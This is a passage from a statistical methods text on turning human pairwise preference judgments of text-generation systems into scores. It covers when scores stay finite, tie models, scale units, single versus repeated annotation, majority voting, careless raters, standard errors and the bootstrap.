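Suppose again that R wins all 100 comparisons with A, while the other results stay the same. Maximum likelihood now gives A a moderate score of −1.18, because workers preferred A to B 38 times and B to R 29 times. If A's score were far below R's, at least one of these sets of wins would be almost impossible under the model. However, the scores fit the comparisons between R and A poorly, since they predict that R should win only 88% of them.

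Suppose that R wins all 300 of its comparisons against A, B and C. Raising R's score always makes these wins more probable, and R has no losses that a higher score would make less probable. L keeps rising towards a limit it never reaches, so R has no best score. A program may still print a large number for R, but that number depends on when the program stopped searching.

The same can happen to a group. If two new systems beat three old ones in every comparison, the data can still show how far apart the two new systems are, but not how far they are above the old ones. Finite scores require that, however you divide the competitors into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Han, Xu and Chen (2020) state this condition in nearly these words in *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks*. You can also check it by drawing an arrow from each winner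 to each competitor it has beaten. The scores are finite and unique if you can follow arrows from any competitor to any other.

Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 proved this for the Bradley–Terry model, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) recounts. *Analysis of Thurstone-Motivated Models in the Case of Non-Evaluable Data* (Kovács, Orbán-Mihálykó and Mihálykó, 2025) gives the same condition for a wide family of models that includes Thurstone's. Choosing a different zero point does not remove the condition. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that, for the Bradley–Terry model, the condition is the same whether researchers fix one score or the average.

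The condition is easy to meet with four competitors and 100 judgments per pair, unless one competitor is far better or worse than the rest. It is harder to meet with many competitors and few comparisons. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) simulates Thurstone's model with at most one judgment per pair. With 100 competitors, the condition failed every time when about 5% of the pairs were judged, and almost always held when about 21% were judged.

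### Ways to keep the scores finite

The bluntest remedy is to remove the competitors that cause the problem. Han and colleagues did this with professional tennis results, deleting players who had never won or never lost, which left 954 players and nearly 26,000 matches. This makes less sense in a study of text systems, because the undefeated system is probably the one people most want to know about.

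A second remedy is to alter the counts. Tsukida and Gupta describe a common version that moves half a win to the loser of a unanimous pair, so that 10–0 becomes 9.5–0.5. Another version adds one win to each side of every pair. A third remedy leaves the counts alone but adds a prior, an assumption about which scores were plausible before anyone collected data. Tsukida and Gupta's prior treats the scores as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The quantity to maximise becomes

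L − Σ μ(i)² / 2.

The new term penalises scores far from zero, so no score can run off to infinity. For two systems with a unanimous result, the remedies give these distances:

| Remedy | After 10–0 | After 100–0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | Infinite |
| Move half a win to the loser | 1.64 | 2.58 |
| Add one win to each side | 1.38 | 2.33 |
| Normal prior | 1.76 | 2.62 |

All three remedies give a larger distance after 100 judgments than after 10, which is reasonable because a longer unbroken run of wins is stronger evidence of a large gap. But the exact distance depends on the remedy as well as the data.

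Making the adjustment tiny does not remove this dependence. Kovács and colleagues consider three competitors, two of which have never met but have beaten the third every time, one with twice as many wins as the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a vanishingly small count to both sides of every pair gives the one with more wins a 59% chance of beating the other. Adding it only to pairs that have met raises this to 67%. Neither figure has much to do with quality, because both competitors have perfect records and one played more often.

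#### A disagreement about the normal prior

Tsukida and Gupta tested the remedies on simulated data, where they knew the true scores. In one test, they simulated 25 people judging every pair of ten competitors, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of several ranges of true scores. Least squares with altered counts became less accurate as the competitors moved further apart, while the maximum-likelihood methods did better. The normal prior gave consistently good results, and Tsukida and Gupta recommend it when the competitors are likely to be at least one standard deviation apart.

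Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk reached a less favourable conclusion about the normal prior. They simulated 10,000 studies of five competitors, spaced so that each would beat the next 75% of the time. The prior made the estimates vary much less from study to study but moved them far from the true scores. A researcher would therefore have seen a small margin of error around inaccurate scores.

Both results are plausible, because a prior that pulls scores together reduces noise but also shrinks real differences. Whether the prior helps depends on how much data there is and how far apart the competitors really are. In the four-competitor example, the normal prior would shrink the gaps by less than half a percent with 100 judgments per pair, and by roughly 8% with five.

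A difference in units may also have contributed. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's unit is about two-thirds the size of Tsukida and Gupta's, so a standard deviation of 1 is a narrower spread on their scale. If they used the formula without converting it, their prior pulled the scores together more strongly than Tsukida and Gupta intended.

#### The finite-distance prior

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk propose a prior on the distances between competitors instead of on the scores. For each pair that workers compared, they first calculate how likely its results would be at every possible distance. A unanimous result would make all large distances equally likely, so they change it to the nearest non-unanimous one, such as 29–1 instead of 30–0. Averaging these likelihood curves over all pairs shows which distances are typical in the study. They then add 0.1 to the average curve, which keeps unusually large distances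 possible, and multiply each pair's likelihood by the height of the resulting curve at the proposed distance.

In a simulation with six competitors, each with a 91% chance of beating the next, plain maximum likelihood overestimated the gaps between scores on average, because judges were unanimous on some pairs by chance. Leaving out those pairs made the estimated gaps too small. The finite-distance prior removed much of the error and helped most when there were few judges. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn that errors can be very large with fewer than 20 judges.

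This prior has two drawbacks. Its typical distance is based on the same results it helps to interpret, so one odd set of judgments can influence the scores twice. The added 0.1 also means that the function is no longer guaranteed to be concave, so a program could in principle stop at a peak that is not the highest. Mantiuk and Pérez Ortiz provide the method as free Matlab code, so it is easy to run the analysis with and without the prior. If the order of the systems differs between the two runs, the study needs more judgments.

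### What to do with ties

Thurstone's model doesn't allow ties, because two perceived values are never exactly equal. Researchers can avoid ties by making workers choose, as Thurstone did. A worker with no preference then has to guess. Guesses add noise, but they don't favour either system if each system's texts appear equally often in each position.

If workers may declare a tie, the simplest policy gives each side half a win. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated judges who declared a tie whenever the perceived difference fell below a threshold that varied around 0.7 units on their scale. Counting ties as half-wins made the scores more stable than forced choices did, but it always made the gaps between scores too small. The added error outweighed the gain in stability, so they advise against offering a tie unless the analysis models ties.

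Such a model adds a threshold t to Thurstone's. As in Hopkins and May's example, workers declare a tie when the perceived difference is below t. With σ(i,j) equal to 1, the probabilities are

i wins: Φ(μ(i) − μ(j) − t)

j wins: Φ(μ(j) − μ(i) − t)

tie: whatever remains.

*Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (Gyarmati, Mihálykó and colleagues, 2025) estimates the tie threshold t by maximum likelihood along with the scores. Suppose system i wins 50 judgments against j, loses 20 and ties 30. A win rate of 50% means that the distance between their scores equals t, and a loss rate of 20% means that the distance plus t is 0.84, so both are 0.42. Counting each tie as half a win would give i a win rate of 65% and a distance of 0.39, slightly too small. Dropping the ties would give 50 wins out of 70 and a distance of 0.57, much too large.

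Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk believe that modelling ties requires also collecting judgments of identical items. The calculation above doesn't need these judgments, but it relies on the threshold being the same for every pair. One could test that assumption by showing workers some pairs of equal quality.

Ties also affect whether the scores are finite. If a tie counts as half a win for each system, a single tie can keep an otherwise undefeated system's score from growing without limit. In the threshold model, a tie has this effect only if other results keep the threshold finite.

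#### Tie models in the Bradley–Terry family

Ameli and colleagues tried two tie models in their analysis of chatbot votes. The Rao–Kupper model uses a threshold, like the one above, with the logistic curve in place of the normal one. Davidson's model has no threshold. It gives each competitor a positive strength and sets the chances of a win, a loss and a tie in the proportions

π(i) : π(j) : ν × √(π(i) × π(j)),

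where π is the strength and ν controls how common ties are. If every pair has equally many judgments, Davidson's model ranks the competitors in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). Half-wins would produce that same order, so in a balanced study the choice between these two methods affects the distances but not the ranking.

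*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compares Davidson's model with three simpler ways of handling ties: a full win for both sides, half a win for both, and no win for either. Davidson's model fitted clearly worst, which surprised the researchers. The comparison may be unfair, however, because Davidson's model had to predict the ties, while the other methods removed them or turned them into wins before fitting. The ties also came from a rule that treated small differences between algorithms as negligible, not from people's judgments.

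#### Do ties mean that two systems are equal?

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question whether ties provide much information about the systems. They studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30% to 40% of the votes were ties. Four rating methods predicted each vote in order, then used the result to update the chatbots' ratings. Skipping the updates for ties improved prediction accuracy by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, even though the methods still had to predict ties. These gains are relative, and in a typical case accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

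Ties depended partly on the question. Tang and colleagues had a language model grade 3,000 of the questions, and ties were 37% more likely for those graded very easy and 35% more likely for those graded as having the most objective answers. The difference between the two chatbots' ratings hardly mattered, since ties were only 4% to 11% less likely even for the tenth of votes with the largest differences.

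Tang and colleagues conclude that ties mostly do not show that two chatbots are equally good. The last finding supports this less than it seems to, because the threshold model predicts almost the same thing. With a threshold of 0.42, equal systems would tie 33% of the time and systems 0.42 apart would tie 30% of the time, a relative drop of 8%. The effect of easy questions is a more serious problem for the model because it suggests that the threshold, or the typical distance between two answers, changes with the prompt. A single t for the whole study then describes an average over easy and hard prompts.

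### Choosing a unit

The scores so far use the unit in which σ(i,j) is 1, which Tsukida and Gupta prefer because it keeps the formulas short. Thurstone's 1927 unit was the spread of a single competitor, and in that unit the scores would be 1.41 times as large.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk choose the unit so that a lead of 1 corresponds to a win rate of 75%, halfway between a coin toss and certainty. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.6745, this means multiplying the original scores by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826. In the worked example, the three units give:

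| | σ(i,j) = 1 | Each spread = 1 | 75% win rate = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.89 | −1.26 | −1.32 |
| B | −0.59 | −0.83 | −0.87 |
| C | −0.27 | −0.38 | −0.40 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 75% unit is the easiest to explain to readers who don't know the normal curve. System A trails the human references by a little more than one unit, so people prefer the references a little more than 75% of the time. A lead of two units corresponds to 91%, not 100%.

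Researchers who study images often call the 75% unit a just-noticeable difference. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk consider this name misleading, because a blurred photograph and a grainy one can look obviously different and still be equally poor copies of the original. They call the unit a just-objectionable difference instead. The same caution applies to text, where a terse summary and a chatty one may have identical scores even though any reader can tell them apart.

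The second and third columns differ by only about 5%, so a reader could easily mistake one for the other. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state its unit, or at least the win rate that a lead of 1 represents.

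## The noise from one judgment per pair

In the worked example with systems A, B and C, only one worker judged each pair of texts, a practice called single annotation. If 60% of workers would prefer the first of two summaries, a single worker has a 40% chance of picking the second. The observed win rate for that pair is either 0% or 100%, and neither is close to 60%.

A system's score, however, combines judgments of many pairs. B beat A on 62 of 100 prompts, and over that many prompts the effects of who happened to judge which pair mostly cancel out. Similarly, an opinion poll measures a country's opinion well with a thousand answers from different towns, even though one voter's answer is poor evidence about their town.

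Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured reliability for both individual summaries and whole systems. Sixty crowd workers ranked summaries of 100 news articles by coherence, with five summaries and three workers per article. Agreement on individual summaries was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43. Steen and Markert then repeatedly split the judgments into two halves that shared neither workers nor articles, and scored the systems separately in each half. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.98. When workers ranked the summaries by how repetitive they were, alpha was only 0.18, but the correlation was still 0.91. High correlations are easy to get with five systems of very different quality, so these figures don't show that half the data could separate two close systems.

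### New prompts or repeated judgments

A researcher who can pay for 300 judgments can collect one on each of 300 pairs of texts or three on each of 100 pairs. The better choice depends on how much the win rate varies between prompts. For a prompt s, p(s) is the share of workers who would prefer system i's text to system j's. Over all prompts, p(s) has mean p, the overall win rate, and variance τ². The variance is large if i is much better than j on some prompts and much worse on others.

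A single judgment on a random prompt is a win for i with probability p, so its variance is p(1−p). Of this, τ² comes from the choice of prompt and the remaining p(1−p) − τ² from the choice of worker. Averaging the answers of K workers on the same pair reduces only the second part, which leaves a variance of

τ² + (p(1−p) − τ²) / K

for each pair. With B judgments in all, there are B/K pairs to average over. Dividing by B/K gives the variance of the estimated win rate:

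[p(1−p) + (K−1)τ²] / B.

Every judgment after the first on a pair adds τ² to the top of this fraction, so the variance is smallest when K is 1. If the win rate is the same on every prompt, τ² is zero and K makes no difference. If workers always agree, τ² equals p(1−p), and a second judgment on the same pair adds no information.

Suppose that p is 0.62, as for B against A, and that τ² is 0.05. The win rate on individual prompts then typically lies about 22 percentage points above or below 62%. With 300 judgments, the options compare as follows:

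| Judgments per pair | Pairs of texts | Standard error of the win rate | Judgments needed to match single annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.028 | 300 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.031 | 364 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.033 | 427 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.038 | 555 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.048 | 873 |

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true win rate. Collecting three judgments per pair would take a budget over 40% larger to match the precision of collecting one. Using one judgment per pair also makes the standard error easier to calculate, because τ² drops out of the formula when K is 1.

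*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that a study needs about 2.63/δ² judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting a win rate that differs from one half by δ, at the 5% significance level. That is 183 judgments for a win rate of 62% and 731 for one of 56%. The rule assumes independent judgments. With three judgments per pair and the variation in the example above, the 183 would become about 260.

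Some current studies fall far short of these numbers. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a single annotator judged each of 30 pairs of stories and other creative texts. If there are no ties, one side must win at least 21 of the 30 comparisons for the result to be significant.

### When prompts are scarce

The formula assumes that new prompts are plentiful and cost nothing. With only 100 prompts, one judgment on each gives a standard error of 0.049, and two more on each reduce it to 0.033. The extra judgments are well worth collecting if the alternative is to stop. But no number of workers could bring the error below 0.022, because the choice of 100 prompts contributes that much by itself.

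New prompts can also be expensive. If preparing another pair of texts costs c times as much as a judgment, the best number of judgments per pair is roughly

√(c × (p(1−p) − τ²) / τ²).

In the example, a second judgment becomes worthwhile once a new pair costs more than about half as much as a judgment. A new pair usually costs far less than that for chatbots, which can answer thousands of stored questions in minutes. GDPval is at the other extreme, with tasks that take seven hours and comparisons that take one. If c were 7 and the preferences varied as in the example, five judgments per pair would be best. The true value of c is lower because OpenAI can reuse each task for many models, but having three experts judge each output was still reasonable.

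### When a few workers do most of the judging

The formula also assumes that researchers draw a new worker at random for every judgment. In practice, the same person often judges dozens of pairs. A comparison cancels out a worker's general strictness, but not a preference for one system's style. For example, someone who likes short answers will favour the terser system across prompts.

Suppose each worker has a personal win rate for system i, with variance v between workers. If every worker judges m pairs and no pair has more than one judgment, the variance of the estimated win rate is

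[p(1−p) + (m−1)v] / B.

If v is 0.01, personal win rates typically differ from the average by ten percentage points. With 300 judgments from 60 workers, the standard error is 0.030, close to the ideal 0.028. If three workers do all the judging, it is 0.064. In this example, using too few workers increases the standard error far more than collecting three judgments per pair does.

Steen and Markert found that researchers rarely consider this. They surveyed 95 human evaluations of summaries from 2017 to 2019, and only 26 fully described who judged what. In nearly all of those, a few people judged everything. Steen and Markert then simulated studies of equally good systems, with workers whose habits matched those in their own data. Standard significance tests, which treat all judgments as independent, showed a significant difference up to eight times as often as they should have. The simulated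 workers rated single summaries, but a shared taste for one system would distort comparisons in the same way. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a related result for ratings of toxicity and chatbot safety. Studies needed more ratings to reach significance when the simulation modelled each rater's behaviour across items.

### Single and repeated judgments at equal cost

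In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021) tested how many judgments it takes to find the better of two models. They compared four strategies. One random worker could decide each pair, or a majority of five or seven, or two workers with a third to break ties. After each pair, a program checked whether the leading model's share of the pairs exceeded one half by more than

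√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of pairs decided so far and δ is the accepted risk of error. If so, it stopped and declared a winner.

Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues first simulated workers who were all fairly competent. They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk two cents per judgment to choose the more natural of two short computer-written sentences. Ten workers judged each of 500 pairs, and the researchers drew 100 random samples from these answers for each strategy. One comparison was easy because one model had learned from only about 1,300 sentences instead of 600,000. The researchers ran the other, harder comparison on two different days. The table shows the average number of judgments before a decision, with δ set at 0.1%. The simulation in the table is the easiest of the three, in which the better model won about 61% of judgments.

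| Who decides each pair | Simulation | Easy comparison | Hard comparison, first day | Hard comparison, second day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 338 | 19 | 356 | 281 |
| Two workers, a third if they disagree | 461 | 43 | 519 | 430 |
| Majority of five | 722 | 70 | 671 | 668 |
| Majority of seven | 866 | 98 | 823 | 954 |

Using one worker per pair took the fewest judgments in every test. Majority votes waste judgments when workers agree, as in the easy comparison. The stopping rule allows no winner before the 14th pair, even if one model wins every time. Panels of seven reached a decision after exactly 14 pairs, or 98 judgments. Single workers made a few odd choices and needed 19 pairs, but that took only 19 judgments.

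The figure of 356 for the first day is too favourable, because each run with single workers had only 500 judgments to draw on and 20% of the runs ended without a decision. The majority strategies could use several times as many judgments and always reached a decision. On the second day, every run with single workers reached a decision, and these runs still needed far fewer judgments than the majority strategies. The stopping rule is valid only for a number of pairs fixed in advance, so checking after every pair raises the risk of a wrong decision above 0.1%.

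The simulation also tested having one person judge every pair, which did as well as using a new worker each time, with an average of 344 judgments. That result depends on the simulated workers, who differed in skill but had no personal preference for either model.

#### Ratings of answers and translations

Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2022) compared one rating per answer with three in *GENIE: Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*. Three crowd workers rated each of 360 answers from a question-answering model, and the researchers repeated this on three different weekdays. They then repeatedly drew samples of equal size from the ratings, with either one or three per answer. Average scores varied noticeably less with one rating per answer, on both two-point and five-point scales and with both averages and majority votes. GENIE, their public system for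 ranking text generators, therefore collects one rating per text.

A stricter test is whether a repeated study would rank the systems in the same way. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. Three translators judged every system's version of each of 181 documents. Riley and colleagues simulated many small studies by sampling from these judgments, then measured how often every significant difference in one study pointed the same way in another. Studies with one judgment per translation were consistently more stable by this measure than studies with two judgments per translation on half as many documents.

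Riley and colleagues drew new documents for each simulated study, so their finding concerns systems' quality on documents in general. A company that always tests on the same fixed set needs to worry less about which documents it chose. Riley and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to non-experts. The formula suggests that disagreement among crowd workers would reduce the advantage of single annotation, because repeated judgments would then add more new information, but would not reverse it.

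Having one translator judge all the systems' versions of a document mattered even more, roughly doubling the stability of the German rankings compared with assigning translations to people at random. A pairwise comparison has part of this benefit automatically, since the same worker sees both texts.

#### An argument for more judgments per item

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a budget is often better spent on more responses per item than on more items. They simulated tests in which two models predict human answers, such as whether a comment is toxic, and looked for the cheapest design that could tell the models apart. The best design depended on what the test measured. One measure, accuracy, counts how often a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. For toxicity, the best design for accuracy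 had one response per comment. Another measure compares the full spread of a model's answers with that of human answers, so a model does well on a comment that divides people 60 to 40 if its own answers divide similarly. For that measure, the best design had 120 responses per comment.

This is compatible with the case for single annotation, because one answer per prompt is enough to estimate an average over prompts, though not to show how people divide on a given item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found in simulations that the choice between more items and more responses per item depends on the measure. More items were better when the test counted the items on which each model came closer to the human answers, and more responses per item were better when it measured the average size of the models' errors. A system score is computed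 from average win rates, so it is the kind of measure that benefits more from extra items. Accuracy did need many responses per item in some of Pandita and colleagues' tests with 12 possible answers, but a comparison of two texts has only two or three.

### What a second judgment reveals

Single annotation gives no information about how far workers agree. Suppose that system X wins 70% of its judgments against system Y, with one judgment per pair. Any of these situations could produce that result:

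| Situation | Win rate of X | Agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|
| On every prompt, 70% of workers prefer X's text | 70% | 58% |
| All workers prefer X's text on 70% of prompts and Y's on the rest | 70% | 100% |
| All workers prefer X's text on 75% of prompts and Y's on the rest, but 20% of answers are random | 70% | 82% |
| All workers prefer X's text on every prompt, but 60% of answers are random | 70% | 58% |

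In the first situation, people have different tastes. In the second, X is better for some tasks and Y for others. In the last, X is better for everyone, and the researcher needs more careful workers.

A second judgment on some of the pairs would help to tell these cases apart. On prompt s, two workers both choose i's text with probability p(s)² and both choose j's with probability (1−p(s))². Together these make 1 − 2p(s)(1−p(s)). The average of p(s)² over all prompts is p² + τ², so the average agreement is

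1 − 2[p(1−p) − τ²].

With p at 0.62 and τ² at 0.05, two workers agree 63% of the time. Without variation between prompts, they would agree 53% of the time. Researchers can therefore work backwards from observed agreement to τ²:

τ² = p(1−p) − (1 − agreement) / 2.

Collecting a second judgment on a small subset of pairs reduces precision only slightly. In the example, a researcher could use the same 300 judgments on 200 pairs, collecting two for 100 of the pairs and one for each of the rest. The standard error would rise from 0.028 to 0.030. The estimate of τ² would be rough, with a standard error of 0.024, but good enough to show whether prompts differ a lot. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) argues for one answer per item in large tests but recommends collecting several per item on a small sample first, so that researchers can spot problems with the instructions or the choice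 of workers.

The formula also gives a simple meaning to chance-corrected agreement. If chance agreement is 1 − 2p(1−p), then kappa equals τ² / (p(1−p)), the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts. The variance of the estimated win rate becomes

p(1−p) × [1 + (K−1)κ] / B.

For overall quality in CrowdRAG-25, alpha was 0.17, so five judgments on one pair were worth about as much as three on separate pairs. Judgments on new prompts improve system scores more than extra judgments on the same texts, although low agreement is often given as a reason to ask more people about each text. The advantage of new prompts is small when agreement is low.

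#### Careless workers and contested texts

Repeated judgments can't always distinguish careless workers from workers with different tastes. In the table of four situations, agreement is 58% both when tastes differ and when workers often click at random, so researchers need other evidence about the workers. Agreement can't identify careless workers in GENIE at all, because no two workers rate the same text, so Khashabi and colleagues mixed in test questions with known answers. They replaced the model's output in some of these with a correct answer, and in others with a correct answer to a different question, which looked plausible at a glance but was almost always wrong.

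In an evaluation of German-to-English translation, about 10% of the items were test questions, which identified five of the 88 workers as unreliable. Even five could do harm, because in earlier trials such workers had sometimes completed up to half of all the tasks. A similar test for comparisons could pair a good answer to the prompt with a good answer to a different prompt. Careful workers should almost always choose the relevant one, whatever their taste in style.

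Finding the pairs that divide people takes many judgments on each pair. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of chatbot answers, 12,500 in all, to study how opinions differ on open-ended questions. If preferences varied as in the example above, one judgment on each of about 2,050 pairs would have measured an overall win rate just as well, but would not have shown whether a given pair split people 13 to 12 or 24 to 1.

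### Random answers shrink the scores

Random answers do more than add noise. If a share r of the answers are coin flips, a true win rate of p becomes

(1−r)p + r/2.

If 20% of judgments are coin flips, a 75% win rate becomes 0.8 × 75% + 10% = 70%. Under Thurstone's model, this reduces the distance between the systems from 0.67 to 0.52, and collecting more data doesn't correct the error.

Careless answers shrink larger distances by a larger proportion, so multiplying all the scores by a constant can't restore the true spacing. A true win rate of 55% becomes 54%, which reduces the distance by about 20%. A rate of 95% becomes 86%, which reduces the distance by 34%, from 1.64 to 1.08. Even a system that every careful worker prefers on every prompt would win only 90% of the judgments, so no distance could exceed 1.28.

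If researchers know r, they can reverse the calculation:

true win rate = (observed win rate − r/2) / (1−r).

For an observed 70%, this gives (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 75%. The correction also multiplies the standard error by 1/(1−r), here 1.25. This study would need well over 50% more judgments to be as precise as one without coin flips.

*Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general version that allows ties and uneven errors. It uses a table of nine probabilities for how often a true win, tie or loss is recorded as each of the three outcomes. Multiplying this table by the true rates gives the observed rates. Deriu and colleagues designed the method for software that judges texts, and they estimate the table by comparing the software's answers with people's. For human workers, the table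 could be estimated from a set of test questions. Because the table is an estimate, the method carries its uncertainty into the final result. The method also assumes that errors don't depend on how difficult the prompt is. This is probably false for human judges, since a tired worker may still notice an answer in the wrong language but miss a subtle factual error.

### Why a majority vote measures something else

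Another way to deal with careless answers is to ask several workers about each pair and record only the majority's choice. If each worker chooses i's text with probability q, a majority of three chooses it with probability

3q² − 2q³.

Taking the majority of three workers' judgments works well when careful workers agree and the only problem is random clicking. If 20% of judgments are random, a single worker picks the better text 90% of the time and a majority of three picks it 97% of the time.

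Majority voting treats a genuine difference of opinion in the same way, however. Suppose 60% of workers prefer system i's text on every prompt:

| Judges per pair | Win rate of i | Distance under Thurstone's model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 0.25 |
| Majority of three | 65% | 0.38 |
| Majority of five | 68% | 0.47 |
| Majority of seven | 71% | 0.55 |

The distance more than doubles across the rows, even though the texts and the workers' opinions stay the same. With a large enough panel, i would win every pair and the distance would be infinite. Single judgments measure how often a random worker prefers i's text on a random prompt, while the votes of a large panel measure the share of prompts on which most workers prefer i's text. Panels of three or seven measure something in between, so scores from studies with different panel sizes aren't comparable.

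Majority voting can even reverse the result. Suppose that on 70% of prompts, 65% of workers prefer X's text, and on the other 30%, everyone prefers Y's. X wins only 0.7 × 65% = 46% of individual judgments, so it loses to Y. But a majority vote among seven workers would choose X's text 80% of the time on the first group of prompts, giving X a win rate of 56%. The vote discards the difference between the mild preference for X and the unanimous preference for Y. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates the same loss with two comments that both get the label "toxic", although raters were much more divided over one than the other.

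A majority vote is also usually inefficient for finding the better system. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one answer per item works better than a majority vote for deciding which of two programs sorts items into two classes more accurately. They also calculated the exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and other settings, and one answer per item was always best. Their proof has exceptions, such as when workers' mistakes systematically favour the worse program.

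When two systems are nearly equal on every prompt, taking the majority of three judgments per pair multiplies a small lead over 50% by at most 1.5. Using the same number of judgments to judge three times as many pairs once each divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73. Majority voting therefore needs at least a third more judgments to detect the same lead.

Researchers who have several judgments per pair can enter each one separately in the count matrix instead of combining them by vote. This keeps the win rate's meaning the same however many workers saw each pair. When they calculate the margin of error, they have to treat judgments on the same pair as related.

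## Margins of error and the choice of pairs

Random error in the win rates causes error in the scores. To report a margin of error, researchers need the standard error of the distance between two systems, which they can calculate from the standard error of the win rate.

With N independent judgments, a win rate of p has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N), which is 0.05 for 100 judgments near an even split. Converting the win rate into a distance d divides small errors by φ(d), the height of the standard normal curve at d:

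standard error of the distance = √(p(1−p)/N) / φ(d).

The curve is 0.399 high at its centre, so the standard error is 0.05/0.399, or 0.125. Away from the centre the curve is lower, and the same error in the win rate becomes a larger error in the distance. For 100 judgments:

| Win rate | Distance | Standard error of the win rate | Height of the curve | Standard error of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
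| 50% | 0 | 0.050 | 0.399 | 0.125 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.136 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.030 | 0.175 | 0.171 |
| 98% | 2.05 | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.289 |

Lopsided win rates are more precise in percentage points, but the low curve more than cancels this advantage.

### The same 600 judgments in different designs

In the worked example, workers judged each of the six pairs formed by A, B, C and the references R 100 times. A simple approximation is to treat every pair as nearly even, so that each distance has a standard error of 0.125. C's lead over A was half the direct distance between them plus a quarter of each of two indirect distances, and each indirect distance is the sum of two measured ones. The variance of the lead is therefore

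(¼ + 4 × 1/16) × 0.125² = ½ × 0.125²,

and its standard error is 0.125/√2, or about 0.09. The same holds for any other difference in the example. With n competitors and N judgments per pair, the general formula is √(π/(nN)). The exact standard errors in the example, which take the uneven win rates into account, range from 0.091 to 0.097.

Thurstone's original method did not include error bars, and some researchers abandoned it for that reason. In *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo*, Montag (2003) simulated many Case V experiments with independent responses and found that the number of competitors and the number of observations predict the error well. The near-even formula depends on the same two numbers.

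Now suppose the researchers spend all 600 judgments on comparisons with R, 200 for each system. Each system's distance from R again has a standard error of 0.09, because the extra direct judgments make up for the lost indirect evidence. But the distance between A and B is now the difference between two separate measurements, and its standard error is 0.09 × √2, or about 0.125. If the references don't matter, the researchers can leave them out and judge each pair of systems 200 times:

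| Design | System against reference | System against system |
|---|---|---|
| All six pairs, 100 judgments each | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Reference only, 200 judgments per system | 0.089 | 0.125 |
| Systems only, 200 judgments per pair | – | 0.072 |

Under the near-even approximation, a reference-only study needs twice as many judgments as an all-pairs study to compare systems with the same precision, however many systems there are.

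### Why separate intervals mislead

The errors in the scores are correlated because each result affects every score. If R wins a few judgments against A by chance, A's score falls, and the scores of B and C fall a little too because they depend partly on comparisons with A. With R's score fixed at zero and all pairs judged equally often, the errors in any two other systems' scores have a correlation of about 0.5.

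Reading the scores' intervals separately ignores this. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so B's runs from −0.76 to −0.42 and C's from −0.44 to −0.09. The intervals overlap, which might suggest that B and C are too close to separate. The proper test uses the variance of the difference:

variance of the difference = variance(i) + variance(j) − 2 × covariance(i,j).

The variance of the difference between B's and C's scores is 0.00785 + 0.00785 − 2 × 0.00393 = 0.00784, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.089. C leads B by 0.32, or 3.6 standard errors. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one study in a thousand.

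Whether the intervals for B and C overlap also depends on the choice of zero. If the researchers set the average score to zero instead, each score's standard error falls to 0.054 and the intervals no longer overlap, although the data are the same. The standard error of the difference between B and C stays at 0.089.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn against using intervals to judge significance and give an example with a stronger correlation. Two scores have variances of 0.431 and 0.683 and a covariance of 0.486. The standard error of their difference is 0.38, but ignoring the covariance would give 1.06. A lead of one unit is 2.7 standard errors with the covariance included and less than one without it.

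A study with many systems also involves many tests. With ten equally good systems, testing all 45 pairs at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. Researchers can use a stricter threshold or decide in advance which pairs matter.

### The bootstrap

The formulas above assume independent judgments. The bootstrap can do without that assumption, because it estimates the error by resampling the study's own data. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's version works as follows:

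1. Draw workers at random from the study until there are as many as in the original. The same worker can be drawn repeatedly, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Build a count matrix from the judgments of the workers drawn, counting a worker's judgments twice if that worker was drawn twice.
3. Calculate the scores by maximum likelihood.
4. Repeat these steps at least 500 times.
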